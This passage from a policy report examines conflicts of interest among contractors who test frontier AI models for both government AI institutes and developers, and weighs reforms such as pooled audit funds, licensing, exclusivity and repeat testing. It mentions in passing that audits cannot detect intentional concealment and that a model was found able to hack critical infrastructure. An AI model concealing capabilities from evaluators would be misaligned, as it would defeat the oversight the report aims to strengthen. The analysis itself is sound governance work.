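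OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

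Restricting an evaluator's access has a security benefit, because the evaluator cannot leak Slack messages it cannot read and will know less about OpenAI if it later works for a competitor. But the same restrictions mean that it may miss a problem that an employee could have quickly explained.

### Whose secrets the terms protect

Most of OpenAI's known terms protect its secrets. On-site work keeps files under the company's control, staff approval lets it reject people it considers a security risk, and redactions keep confidential details out of public reports. The rules on internal models and employees' statements stop evaluators from publishing much of what they may learn. Some terms, such as Transluce's right to report refused requests, protect the evaluator's credibility.

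The terms Transluce and Apollo Research describe contain nothing designed to protect a government's secrets. OpenAI would have little reason to include such protections, since no government is a party to the agreements. On-site work could even expose a government's material. Transluce may run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, using equipment OpenAI supplies. If an evaluator with similar terms brought questions it had written for AISI, OpenAI might be able to see them.

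A government has to protect its test questions in its own contract with the evaluator. It could ban the use of those questions at a developer's offices, approve staff before they move between government and developer work, and require the evaluator to report any request for information about its tests. These terms could conflict with the evaluator's promises to the developer. To check whether AISI's questions had reached OpenAI, an inspector would need to see records that OpenAI controls.

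The evaluator's promises to the developer can also prevent it from sharing useful information with the government. Transluce may discover a serious weakness in an unreleased OpenAI model. It can tell OpenAI's safety committee, but Transluce's announcement mentions no exception that would let it tell a government client. If AISI then hired the same people to test that model, they would know where to look but might not be free to explain why.

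## Does a shared contractor weaken a state's certification of its own developers?

A government that hires a shared contractor can choose the firm, write the contract and send in an inspector. Foreign governments that have to rely on the result can do none of this, and must decide how far to believe the certificate they receive.

Imagine a treaty that bans AI models from giving people certain kinds of help with weapons or cyberattacks. One member state certifies that a new model from one of its own developers complies. The developer tested the model first, then the state's AI institute did, and neither found a violation. But a contractor that also works for the developer did part of the institute's testing.

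Governments have only begun to discuss anything like this. In September 2026 the United States and China proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries' talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). An agreement about models before release would require each country to trust the other's tests far more than a system for incident warnings would.

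### What treaty partners can check

Partners can test a released model themselves if they can buy access to it. If their testers get prohibited help from the model, the partners know that the certificate is wrong. They learn much less if the testers get none, because a more skilful attacker might have got past the model's safeguards, or the developer might be running a stronger version internally. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would not reveal large non-public uses of AI, including cyberattacks.

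Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) lists three difficulties in evaluating another country's model: confirming that testers have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the test effective. A shared contractor mainly affects the test's effectiveness. The contractor would rarely be to blame if a developer submitted a weakened copy of its model. Partners could check for this by repeating some harmless tasks on the released model and comparing the scores.

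To judge the test itself, partners would need the questions, the model's answers and some record of how hard the testers tried. Governments have good reason to refuse. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes "selective disclosure", an approach recommended by Canada's AI institute in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive data about weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. As a result, partners see the least about the subjects the treaty covers.

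Current tests fall well short of what a suspicious partner would want. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, which they considered the most that audits achieved as of January 2026, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and mostly take the company's word for the rest. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but cannot detect intentional concealment. The researchers think verifying cooperation between the US and China might require the highest level, "treaty-grade". At that level, auditors would assume the company was trying to cheat, inspect its facilities at short notice and check records that nobody could secretly alter. The researchers thought this might be possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

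A certificate can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want assurance to lapse or drop to a lower level when a model changes materially, but there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. Partners would need to know who tested the model and which version they tested.

### From a conflict of interest to a weaker certificate

The argument that a shared contractor weakens the certificate has three premises and a conclusion:

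1. The state has reasons to favour its own developers.
2. The contractor has reasons to favour the same developers.
3. Treaty partners cannot see whether either of them has done so.
4. Partners should therefore trust the certificate less than if the contractor had no ties to the developer.

States have such reasons. Their developers bring in jobs, tax revenue and prestige, and under this treaty a company's violation would also put the state in breach. The state may also be a customer. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, note that the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. They argue that all the American government bodies able to evaluate frontier models belong to the executive branch, which would have no incentive to look for hidden behaviour that favoured its own officials.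 A state that wanted AI help with its own cyber operations might also be reluctant to report that a model could provide it.

Governments do not always side with their own companies. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A government in such a dispute might judge that developer too harshly and its rivals too leniently.

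States also have a strong interest in knowing how dangerous their own developers' models are, because a terrorist could use a domestic model against the country where it was built. A state may therefore want an accurate test for itself and a flattering certificate to show other countries. The contractor's conflict of interest could make the test less accurate, and the state's own interests could lead it to misrepresent the results abroad.

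A contractor might go easy on a developer to protect its fees, access and future jobs, without any agreement with the government. If it stopped a test early to please the developer, it would also unintentionally help the government avoid an embarrassing result. Ideally, someone involved in the testing would gain by finding a violation, or at least lose nothing. With a shared contractor, the developer, the state and the contractor could all prefer a clean result.

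The third premise is mostly true, though partners can learn something about the contractor from public contract notices and system cards. They can find out more easily that a conflict exists than whether it affected anything.

If the premises hold, a partner should trust the certificate less, though perhaps only slightly. A partner that already expects the state to lie has little trust to lose. The shared contractor matters most to a partner that thinks the state is honest but might be mistaken, and that was relying on the state's test as a second opinion.

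### When two tests miss the same violation

The value of a second opinion depends on how often both tests go wrong together. Suppose the model does violate the ban, and that the developer's test and the state's test each miss the violation with probability *p*. The probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, one test's failure reveals nothing about the other's. When ρ is 1, they always fail together.

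To picture the formula, suppose the state's test is a copy of the developer's with probability ρ and an independent test otherwise. A copy misses the violation whenever the developer's test does, so both miss it with probability *p*. If the state's test is independent, both miss it with probability *p*². The weighted average of the two cases is ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*², which is the formula rearranged.

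The table uses a *p* of 20%. Its last column assumes that neither test gives false alarms and that a treaty partner initially put the chance that the model broke the ban at 10%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both tests miss a violation | State's test misses it, if the developer's did | Partner's suspicion after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 2.2% |

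At a correlation of 0.5, a violation is three times as likely to escape both tests as it would be if the tests were independent. At a correlation of 1, the state's test adds nothing, and the partner's suspicion falls from 10% to 2.2%, the same as with the developer's test alone. That is still a substantial drop, so a weakened certificate can still be useful.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p* or ρ for dangerous-capability tests. To measure them, researchers would need a set of models whose dangerous abilities they already knew.

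Sharing a contractor could raise the correlation between the two tests' misses in several ways. A virologist who writes questions for both tests may leave out the same laboratory step from both. If the tests use the same questions, a developer that trains its model to refuse them could pass both. Two teams that use the same method for getting around safeguards will also fail against the same defence. These problems can arise even if nobody favours the developer. If the contractor does favour the developer, the state's test, taken alone, would also miss more violations, and the table leaves out this effect.

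Removing the shared contractor would not eliminate the correlation, because developers and governments use many of the same public tests and recruit from the same small group of people. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended. For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want several teams with "no shared dependencies", which would be hard to achieve in a field this small.

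### Would excluding shared contractors make the tests worse?

A state that banned shared contractors might lose its best testers, and a partner might reasonably prefer a good test with a conflict of interest to a bad test without one. The same model gives a rough idea of how much test quality could fall before the loss outweighed the benefit of removing the conflict.

If each test misses 20% of violations and a shared contractor raises the correlation between them to 0.5, a violation has a 12% chance of escaping both. If the state used unconnected testers and the correlation fell to zero, its own test could miss up to 60% of violations, three times as many as before, without the pair doing any worse, because 20% of 60% is 12%. If the shared contractor had raised the correlation only to 0.1, the new testers could miss no more than 28%.

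This calculation holds only if the developer tested its model honestly. A partner that ignores the developer's test has to rely on the state's test alone, and a miss rate of 60% is then worse than one of 20%. Excluding shared contractors therefore makes most sense where partners have some confidence in the developer's testing and want an independent check on it. Where they have none, the quality of the state's test matters more, and an expert contractor with a conflict of interest may be better than an independent but incompetent one. But this assumes that the expert's ties to the developer don't raise the 20% miss rate, which partners could not confirm either.

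### Can the state keep the final judgment in-house?

A state could use shared contractors for technical work and have its own officials decide whether the model complies. This would prevent a contractor from describing a worrying score in reassuring words. Officials could also ask for more tests if the results looked odd.

The institute's staff could not easily spot an attack that nobody tried. In-house judgment therefore works only if the institute employs people who know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Governments hire contractors in large part because they lack such people.

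It also leaves the final conclusion to the state, whose own interests were the first problem in the argument. A treaty partner might prefer a conclusion from an evaluator that neither the state nor the developer could pressure. A shared contractor is poorly placed to be that evaluator because it may want future work from both.

### Political pressure on the American institute

Partners may care less about contractors than about whether politicians can change an institute's findings, and they had reason to in 2026. That April, the American institute's director was fired within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News. The head of NIST, the institute's parent body, became the institute's acting director.

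The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Gizmodo, that Trump administration officials told the institute in June to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the president's executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The institute could keep evaluating models and sharing its work inside the government. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

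In October, the news website The Information reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the institute, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report.

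The Associated Press then reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought a closer relationship with the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions.

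An informal reporting line is hard for a foreign government to assess because it may leave no record of who asked for what. Now that the public reports have ended, partners have also lost one of the few ways they could notice a change in the institute's standards. None of this shows that anyone changed a test result. Political leaders can have legitimate reasons to supervise a small agency, and a national security test will always involve some secrecy.

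The formula can be extended to compare this kind of pressure with a shared contractor. Suppose that when at least one test finds the violation, officials might still suppress the finding and certify the model. If the two tests are independent, a one-in-twelve chance of suppression raises the probability of a false certificate from 4% to 12%. A shared contractor causes the same increase if it raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5. If the chance of suppression were 30%, the probability of a false certificate would be about 33% with independent tests and 38% with a shared contractor. Suppression would then be a larger problem for a partner than the shared contractor.

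For an American certificate in late 2026, political pressure is probably a more serious concern than a shared contractor. It could directly affect the institute's conclusions about every model it tests, whoever did the testing. A shared contractor affects only the work it does, and usually only where its own clients are involved.

The contractor still matters under political pressure, though. An outside evaluator can sometimes protect a finding from politicians, because it has its own reputation and may resign or object publicly if officials misrepresent its work. A contractor that also earns money from the developer would risk offending both clients by doing this. The same contractor might matter more in a country where the institute's political independence was secure, because false certificates would then come mainly from honest mistakes in testing.

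### How much depends on the contractor's job

A shared contractor probably weakens the certificate least when it supplies only some of the test questions. If five suppliers each write a fifth of a test and the institute chooses which questions to use, one supplier's blind spot does not affect most of the test. The institute can also have other experts read the questions first. The risk is much greater if the contractor is the only supplier, if its questions leak to the developer, or if it also writes the threat model.

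Running the test gives a contractor more influence, because it decides how hard to try. The institute can read the records, but it would need skilled staff and a lot of time to work out what a more determined tester would have found. Treaty partners would not see the records. If a shared contractor ran the main test alone, partners would have good reason to give the certificate noticeably less weight on that subject.

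A shared contractor weakens a certification most when it writes the conclusion, because that may be all that partners read. It can choose between "found no violation" and "found no violation in the time available", or leave out a disagreement among the testers. If the institute simply signed the contractor's text, partners could fairly treat it as only slightly better than the developer's own assurance. Writing the conclusion is also the easiest job for a government to keep for itself, since summarising results takes fewer specialists than producing them.

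Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction for people who have recently worked at a frontier developer. They suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, such people could work as subcontractors on a specific technical task but should not lead the audit. They acknowledge that an independent lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor that did all the real work. A treaty partner that saw only the lead auditor's name would not know who had done the work.

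### Joint testing by several states

If several states tested a model together, no single government would control the result. An extra test could help considerably even if it was not very good. Suppose a violation has a 12% chance of escaping the first two tests. A third test that misses 40% of violations would reduce the chance of escaping all three to 4.8%, provided its errors were independent of the others.

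An existing group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could develop such tests. It has ten members, including the AI institutes of Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. China has an AI institute but is not a member. In November 2024 the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran a first joint exercise as a "proof-of-concept", led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes.

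The network held another exercise in February 2025 and a third that July. The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to the report *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025). The United States is not listed among the nine members that took part. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the aim as refining best practices for testing. These exercises taught institutes how to work together, which is much easier than deciding whether one member's developer had broken a treaty.

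Shared methods could make joint tests less useful as independent checks. In July 2026 the network completed guidance on choosing tests, setting up models, scoring answers and drawing out a model's abilities. Such guidance makes results from different countries easier to compare, but if every institute follows the same flawed method, they may all miss the same violation.

The institutes may share contractors too. Signature Science has supplied both the British and American institutes, and so have two of Deloitte's national firms. If a British team confirmed an American result on chemical weapons using questions from the same supplier, the confirmation would be weaker evidence than agreement between two governments would suggest.

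AISI's test of Claude Mythos is the closest thing to a foreign check so far. When Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body with access to assess it, according to CEPA. Within a week, AISI published a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The case shows that an ally can examine another country's most sensitive model and quickly publish a worrying result. But because Anthropic had already said the model was dangerous, we can't infer how either government would react to a finding that embarrassed the certifying state.

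### Review by a rival state

A rival's evaluators would have a strong incentive to find a violation. They would also be less likely to share employers, friends or methods with the developer, so their errors should correlate only weakly with those of the earlier tests. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

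A rival's evaluators might exaggerate a weak result to delay a competitor's model, or use the test to learn how the model works. Because they have an incentive to find fault, a clean result from them would be very persuasive, but an accusation would need much more support.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members, including rivals, fly over one another's territory to observe it, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) uses the treaty as an example of how states can limit an inspection to information they have agreed to reveal. Testing an AI model is harder to limit in this way because testers are trying to discover what it can do, and they may find something neither side expected.

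According to the paper, rivals would find it easier to cooperate on ways to verify claims than on evaluations themselves. Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability can also make a rival's models more capable. A test of dangerous abilities lets anyone trying to build a dangerous model track their progress. Cyber tests may reveal what a country knows about weaknesses in its own networks, and evaluators with special access to a model could tamper with it.

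Trusted execution environments might eventually remove some of these obstacles. These are sealed areas of a computer chip that run only approved code and hide the data inside from the machine's owner. A rival could load its secret questions and a developer could load its secret model, and neither would see what the other had supplied. The chip could also calculate a digital fingerprint of the model, which the version released to the public would have to match. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have taken part in trials of a system that protects both sides in this way, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

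Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and thought secure replacements might take years. Good testers also change their approach as they learn, and may need to retrain the model or look inside it, so the two states would have to agree in advance on far more code than a fixed list of questions would require. Inspectors in a secure data centre would have more freedom, but they could remember what they saw.

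Even a perfectly sealed test has to reveal its result. If a Chinese team learned that an American model could solve 80% of the team's hardest hacking tasks, it would know something valuable about American cyber capabilities. The two states could agree to release only "complies" or "does not comply", but other treaty members would then have to trust the rival's verdict.

That would be especially difficult if the two states disagreed. Suppose the rival reported that the model had given useful help with a biological weapon, and the certifying state replied that the answer was harmless. Other members could settle the matter by reading the question and the answer, but if the rival was right, everyone who read them would have seen instructions for part of a weapon.

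## Which reforms would reduce the conflict, and what would they cost?

Most reform proposals deal with firms that developers hire to audit them. These proposals would take the choice of auditor away from the developer or have someone check the auditor's work. But an AI institute already chooses and pays its own contractors, so a reform helps with contractors that serve both governments and developers only if it covers their work for developers or makes a biased government test easier to detect.

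### A clearinghouse to pay and assign auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would stand between developers and their auditors. It came out on 28 September, the day before the White House Accord.

Developers that opted in would still pay for the audits, through fees to the clearinghouse, but they could no longer pick a lenient firm or drop a strict one because the clearinghouse would assign the auditors. It would also accredit auditors against minimum standards, and the government would directly oversee the audit firms. Garcia and Siegel Singh also want steady funding for new firms, which would help with the shortage of evaluators.

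Suppose SecureBio tested Claude for AISI in the spring and hoped to audit Anthropic in the autumn. If the clearinghouse assigned the autumn job, Anthropic could not withhold it to punish SecureBio for a harsh result in the spring. The Gujarat experiment also assigned auditors and paid them from a central fund, as part of a package of changes that cut false reports.

But Anthropic could still hire SecureBio directly to write test questions, and Accenture would still sell services based on Claude. Developers would still control access to unreleased models unless a law or the membership terms required them to grant it. The clearinghouse would do little to prevent leaks, since an evaluator might see a government's questions one month and a developer's safeguards the next.

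The plan's weakest point is that joining is optional, so a developer that expected a strict auditor could stay out. Kalkar and colleagues instead propose a law requiring developers to pay, just as American law requires public companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, choose the evaluators and pay them.

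Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that met the required standard for expertise, staffing and security. A developer could object to its evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not propose one it preferred. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward evaluators for results it liked.

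Voluntary funds already exist. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over content. The trust holds the board members' contracts but relies on Meta for more money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends an independent manager for a fund that several developers share, partly because competitors that pool money can run into antitrust law. The AI Safety Fund began that way, with the Meridian Institute as its manager.

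Such a fund looks affordable. AISI receives £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. If the six companies that signed the Accord split a fund of that size equally, each would pay £11 million a year. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation, more than the whole fund would cost.

The objections are about evidence and control. Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI, but recommend none because they found so little evidence on how well each works. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes something closer to the present system. Under it, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what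 they expect to be most useful.

Government oversight could also expose the clearinghouse to politics. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less able to act as neutral technical overseers, which is one reason they want private auditors to do the testing. But a White House that could tell the American institute to pause its public reports might also influence which auditor each developer gets. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body approving evaluators need not be part of the government.

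### Licensing and inspecting private auditors

The Accord calls for companies to hire outside evaluators but does not define who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her reading of the Accord is fair.

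*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes the most detailed rules. The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the developer under audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs. Payment should never depend on the result. Firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. Staff who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on the other side.

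Kalkar and colleagues propose a stricter rule on shares, which would remove people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the developer. This would probably cover Bak-Coleman's example of an evaluator who gives shares to a sister. But the rule could also exclude many good evaluators, because frontier AI experts often hold shares in their former employers, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

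A limit on how much of a firm's income can come from one client is harder to set. Other industries often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that supplies 10% or 15% of its fees, and Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI would need a higher figure. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, even if they all paid equally, and only six companies signed the Accord. Anthropic, by contrast, could pay Accenture $200 million a year without coming near 10% of the group's income. The limit would therefore restrict small specialists but not the firm with the most complicated relationship with a developer, unless it counted Faculty's income separately.

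Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The ban would stop a firm from testing safeguards it had helped design, but it would not clearly cover Accenture, which buys from Anthropic and sells to other companies.

Someone would have to enforce these rules. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect audits, have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first, and withdraw an auditor's credentials. Kalkar and colleagues propose inspecting a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes evaluations and evaluations that drew credible complaints. Under their proposal, an evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures could not get new jobs.

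Inspections would make a shared contractor more likely to be caught, and losing its licence would make getting caught much more damaging. But the inspectors would need permission to examine government tests, and security clearances for the classified ones.

Both papers come from people with a stake in the field. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The organisations behind the Kalkar paper include the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence.

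American lawmakers have already started on licensing, as Kalkar and colleagues record:

- Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them.
- California will approve independent verifiers by 2028 but does not oblige any developer to use one.
- Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers.
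- The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require an assessment every six months by evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a newsletter from fathomai, a group that promotes independent verification, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also converging on the idea. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

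Mandatory audits could also temporarily worsen the shared contractor problem. From 2028, developers subject to the Illinois law will need auditors every year, and many qualified people already work for evaluators that AI institutes hire. Another federal draft would have the American institute license evaluators, and the institute might then hesitate to revoke the licence of a firm it needed for its own tests.

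### What exclusivity would do to the supply of evaluators

Under full exclusivity, a contractor could work for governments or for frontier developers, but not both. No developer could offer fees to a government's testers during their government contract, and no firm would hold both sides' secrets at once. But the contractor's staff could still hope for jobs at a developer, and its donors could still own shares in one. Neither the Brundage paper nor the Kalkar paper proposes full exclusivity. The nearest official precedent is the "Contractor X" example in the American procurement rules.

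Three of the American institute's five approved suppliers for chemical and biological tests have worked for Anthropic. If all three chose to work only for developers, the institute would have two left, Battelle and Frontier Design Group. If those three and Faculty all chose the government, Anthropic would lose all four of the outside organisations it credited with specialist biology work on Claude Opus 4.

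Several contractors would have a financial reason to choose developers over governments, since developers can offer Irregular and Faculty far more than AISI has paid them. Signature Science might choose government, because it is a consultancy with other government work to protect. Deloitte could afford to give up either client, so its choice is hard to guess.

A government could pay contractors to work only for it. Suppose a team has eight specialists who each cost £100,000 a year, and managers, offices and computing double that cost. Keeping the whole team would cost £1.6 million a year, about 70% more than the £950,000 AISI agreed to pay Deloitte for at least a year's work. Five such teams would cost £8 million, which is about 12% of AISI's funding and roughly the American institute's entire budget.

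A shortage of evaluators may limit these reforms more than a shortage of money. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on dedicated safety evaluations of frontier AI, including AISI's technical staff of more than 100. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Both may have grown since, but the six people Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI equal 30% to 40% of its estimated January staff, and they cannot test anything for a government while they are there.

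A narrower rule would let a contractor keep both kinds of client but bar it from testing a developer's models for the government while working for that developer. This would remove the most direct conflict, and the drawbacks would be much smaller because the rule wouldn't shrink the whole pool of contractors. One firm could still hold secrets belonging to both sides, so the government would also need a firewall.

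### Rotation and second tests

Rotation limits how long one contractor keeps the same job. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it when several evaluators qualify, so that the current contractor does not win every time. A new team would bring its own questions and methods, and might notice something its predecessor had missed for years.

Rotating contractors would do little to reduce a shared contractor's wish to please a developer, because the government's rotation would not affect its work for that developer. Gujarat's old system already required rotation, and false reports were still common. Rotation would also give more firms access to secret tests. If a biology test moved to a new firm every two years, three firms would know about it after six years. For tests of Claude, the American institute might be able to alternate only between its two suppliers that have no known work for Anthropic.

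Testing the same model twice is more promising. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways of doing this. In replication, a second evaluator reruns the original test with the same prompts and scoring, which can expose coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording. In a robustness assessment, the second evaluator uses its own methods. A government worried about shared contractors needs some of both, because replication alone would not reveal that the original test left out the most dangerous question.

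The Forum says assessors usually replicate results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. That is a sensible way to catch accidental errors, but a contractor could avoid a second look by reporting a score well below the threshold. The government should therefore also choose some tests at random for replication.

The earlier model of shading gives a rough idea of how many tests the government would need to repeat. In its first example, slanting a result was no longer profitable once the chance of discovery reached 12%. If a second team recognised a slanted test half the time and nobody else could catch it, the government would have to repeat 24% of its tests to reach that 12%. If a second test cost as much as the first, the testing bill would rise by about a quarter. Repeats alone would not deter a contractor with far more of a developer's business at stake than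 in this example.

Computing could make repeat tests more expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. That is 4% of the American institute's annual budget and more than its whole order from SecureBio. An ordinary weapons test may need far less. But if the second evaluator also relies on the developer for free tokens, the government's second opinion will have some of the same weaknesses as the first.

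### More testing by government staff

Governments could also do more of the evaluation work themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues list three advantages: security, independence from AI companies and access to classified information. The drawbacks are that it is expensive and does not support outside evaluators. They also note that much of the work on biological tests, such as checking whether a model can help troubleshoot a laboratory method, needs no security clearance. An institute could reserve the threat model and final conclusions for its own staff and contract out the rest.

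If each specialist again cost £200,000 with overheads, 20 more would cost £4 million a year. AISI could cover this with about 6% of its funding, but the American institute would need about half its budget. Government salaries also might not attract the right people.

A federally funded research centre could avoid the salary problem because it can pay more like a private employer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department, free of commercial interests. It would in effect be a contractor that the government set up to work only for itself, and staffing it would take time.

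Government testing could also reduce leaks. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on hidden data in a sealed environment, so nobody can train a model on the questions. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). A similar system for weapons-related tests would require developers to give governments copies of their most valuable models, or governments to trust the developers' servers.

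Government in-house testing concentrates power. Under the 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency helps set the classified cyber benchmarks and also decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can correct the agency's mistakes. Government testers would also still depend on developers for access, and may hope to work for one later.

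### The reforms compared

The costs below are rough estimates based on the figures above.

| Reform | Conflict it reduces | Cost | Loss of expertise | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with assigned auditors | Developers' power to reward or drop their auditors | About £11 million a year from each of six developers | Low | Yes, to make developers take part |
| Licensing and inspection | Shareholdings, reliance on one client, careless or slanted work | No good estimate; hardest on small firms | Moderate if rules on shares are strict | Yes, for licences an official body can revoke |
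| Full exclusivity | Developers' fees; leaks between clients | About £1.6 million a year for each small team | High: perhaps three of five American biology and chemistry suppliers | No |
| Exclusivity for each developer | Fees from the developer whose model the contractor is testing | A second supplier for some models | Moderate | No |
| Rotation | Over-familiarity and repeated blind spots | Start-up costs with each change | Moderate | No |
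| Second tests | Slanted or weak testing | About a quarter more for testing | Low | No, if developers allow access |
| More government staff | Developers' fees; some leaks | About £4 million a year for 20 people | Some loss of recent experience inside developers | No, but it needs a bigger budget |

### What the next contract could include

Several of these reforms need only a buyer who asks for them. Deloitte's £950,000 contract with AISI should have ended by August 2026, even with the optional extension in the original tender. A contract for similar work could include the following terms:

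1. The supplier lists its developer clients, owners and major funders before work starts, and reports changes for two years after it ends. Faculty would then have had to tell AISI about Accenture.
2. The supplier does not test the models of any developer it is working for. AISI gives those models to another firm or to its own staff.
3. The lead tester owns no shares in the developers whose models the team tests. Everyone on the team stays away from developers' work on the same risk during the contract and for six months afterwards.
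4. A second team repeats about a quarter of the tests, some of them with its own methods. AISI chooses at random and does not tell the first team which.
5. AISI writes the conclusions and may publish the supplier's name.

The second tests would cost about £230,000. Paying four specialists £100,000 a year during their six-month wait would add £200,000 if they had no other suitable work. Together, these two terms would add about £430,000, or 45%, to the price of a £950,000 contract. The increase is less than 1% of AISI's annual funding. Finding a second team with no ties to the same developer might be harder than paying for these terms.
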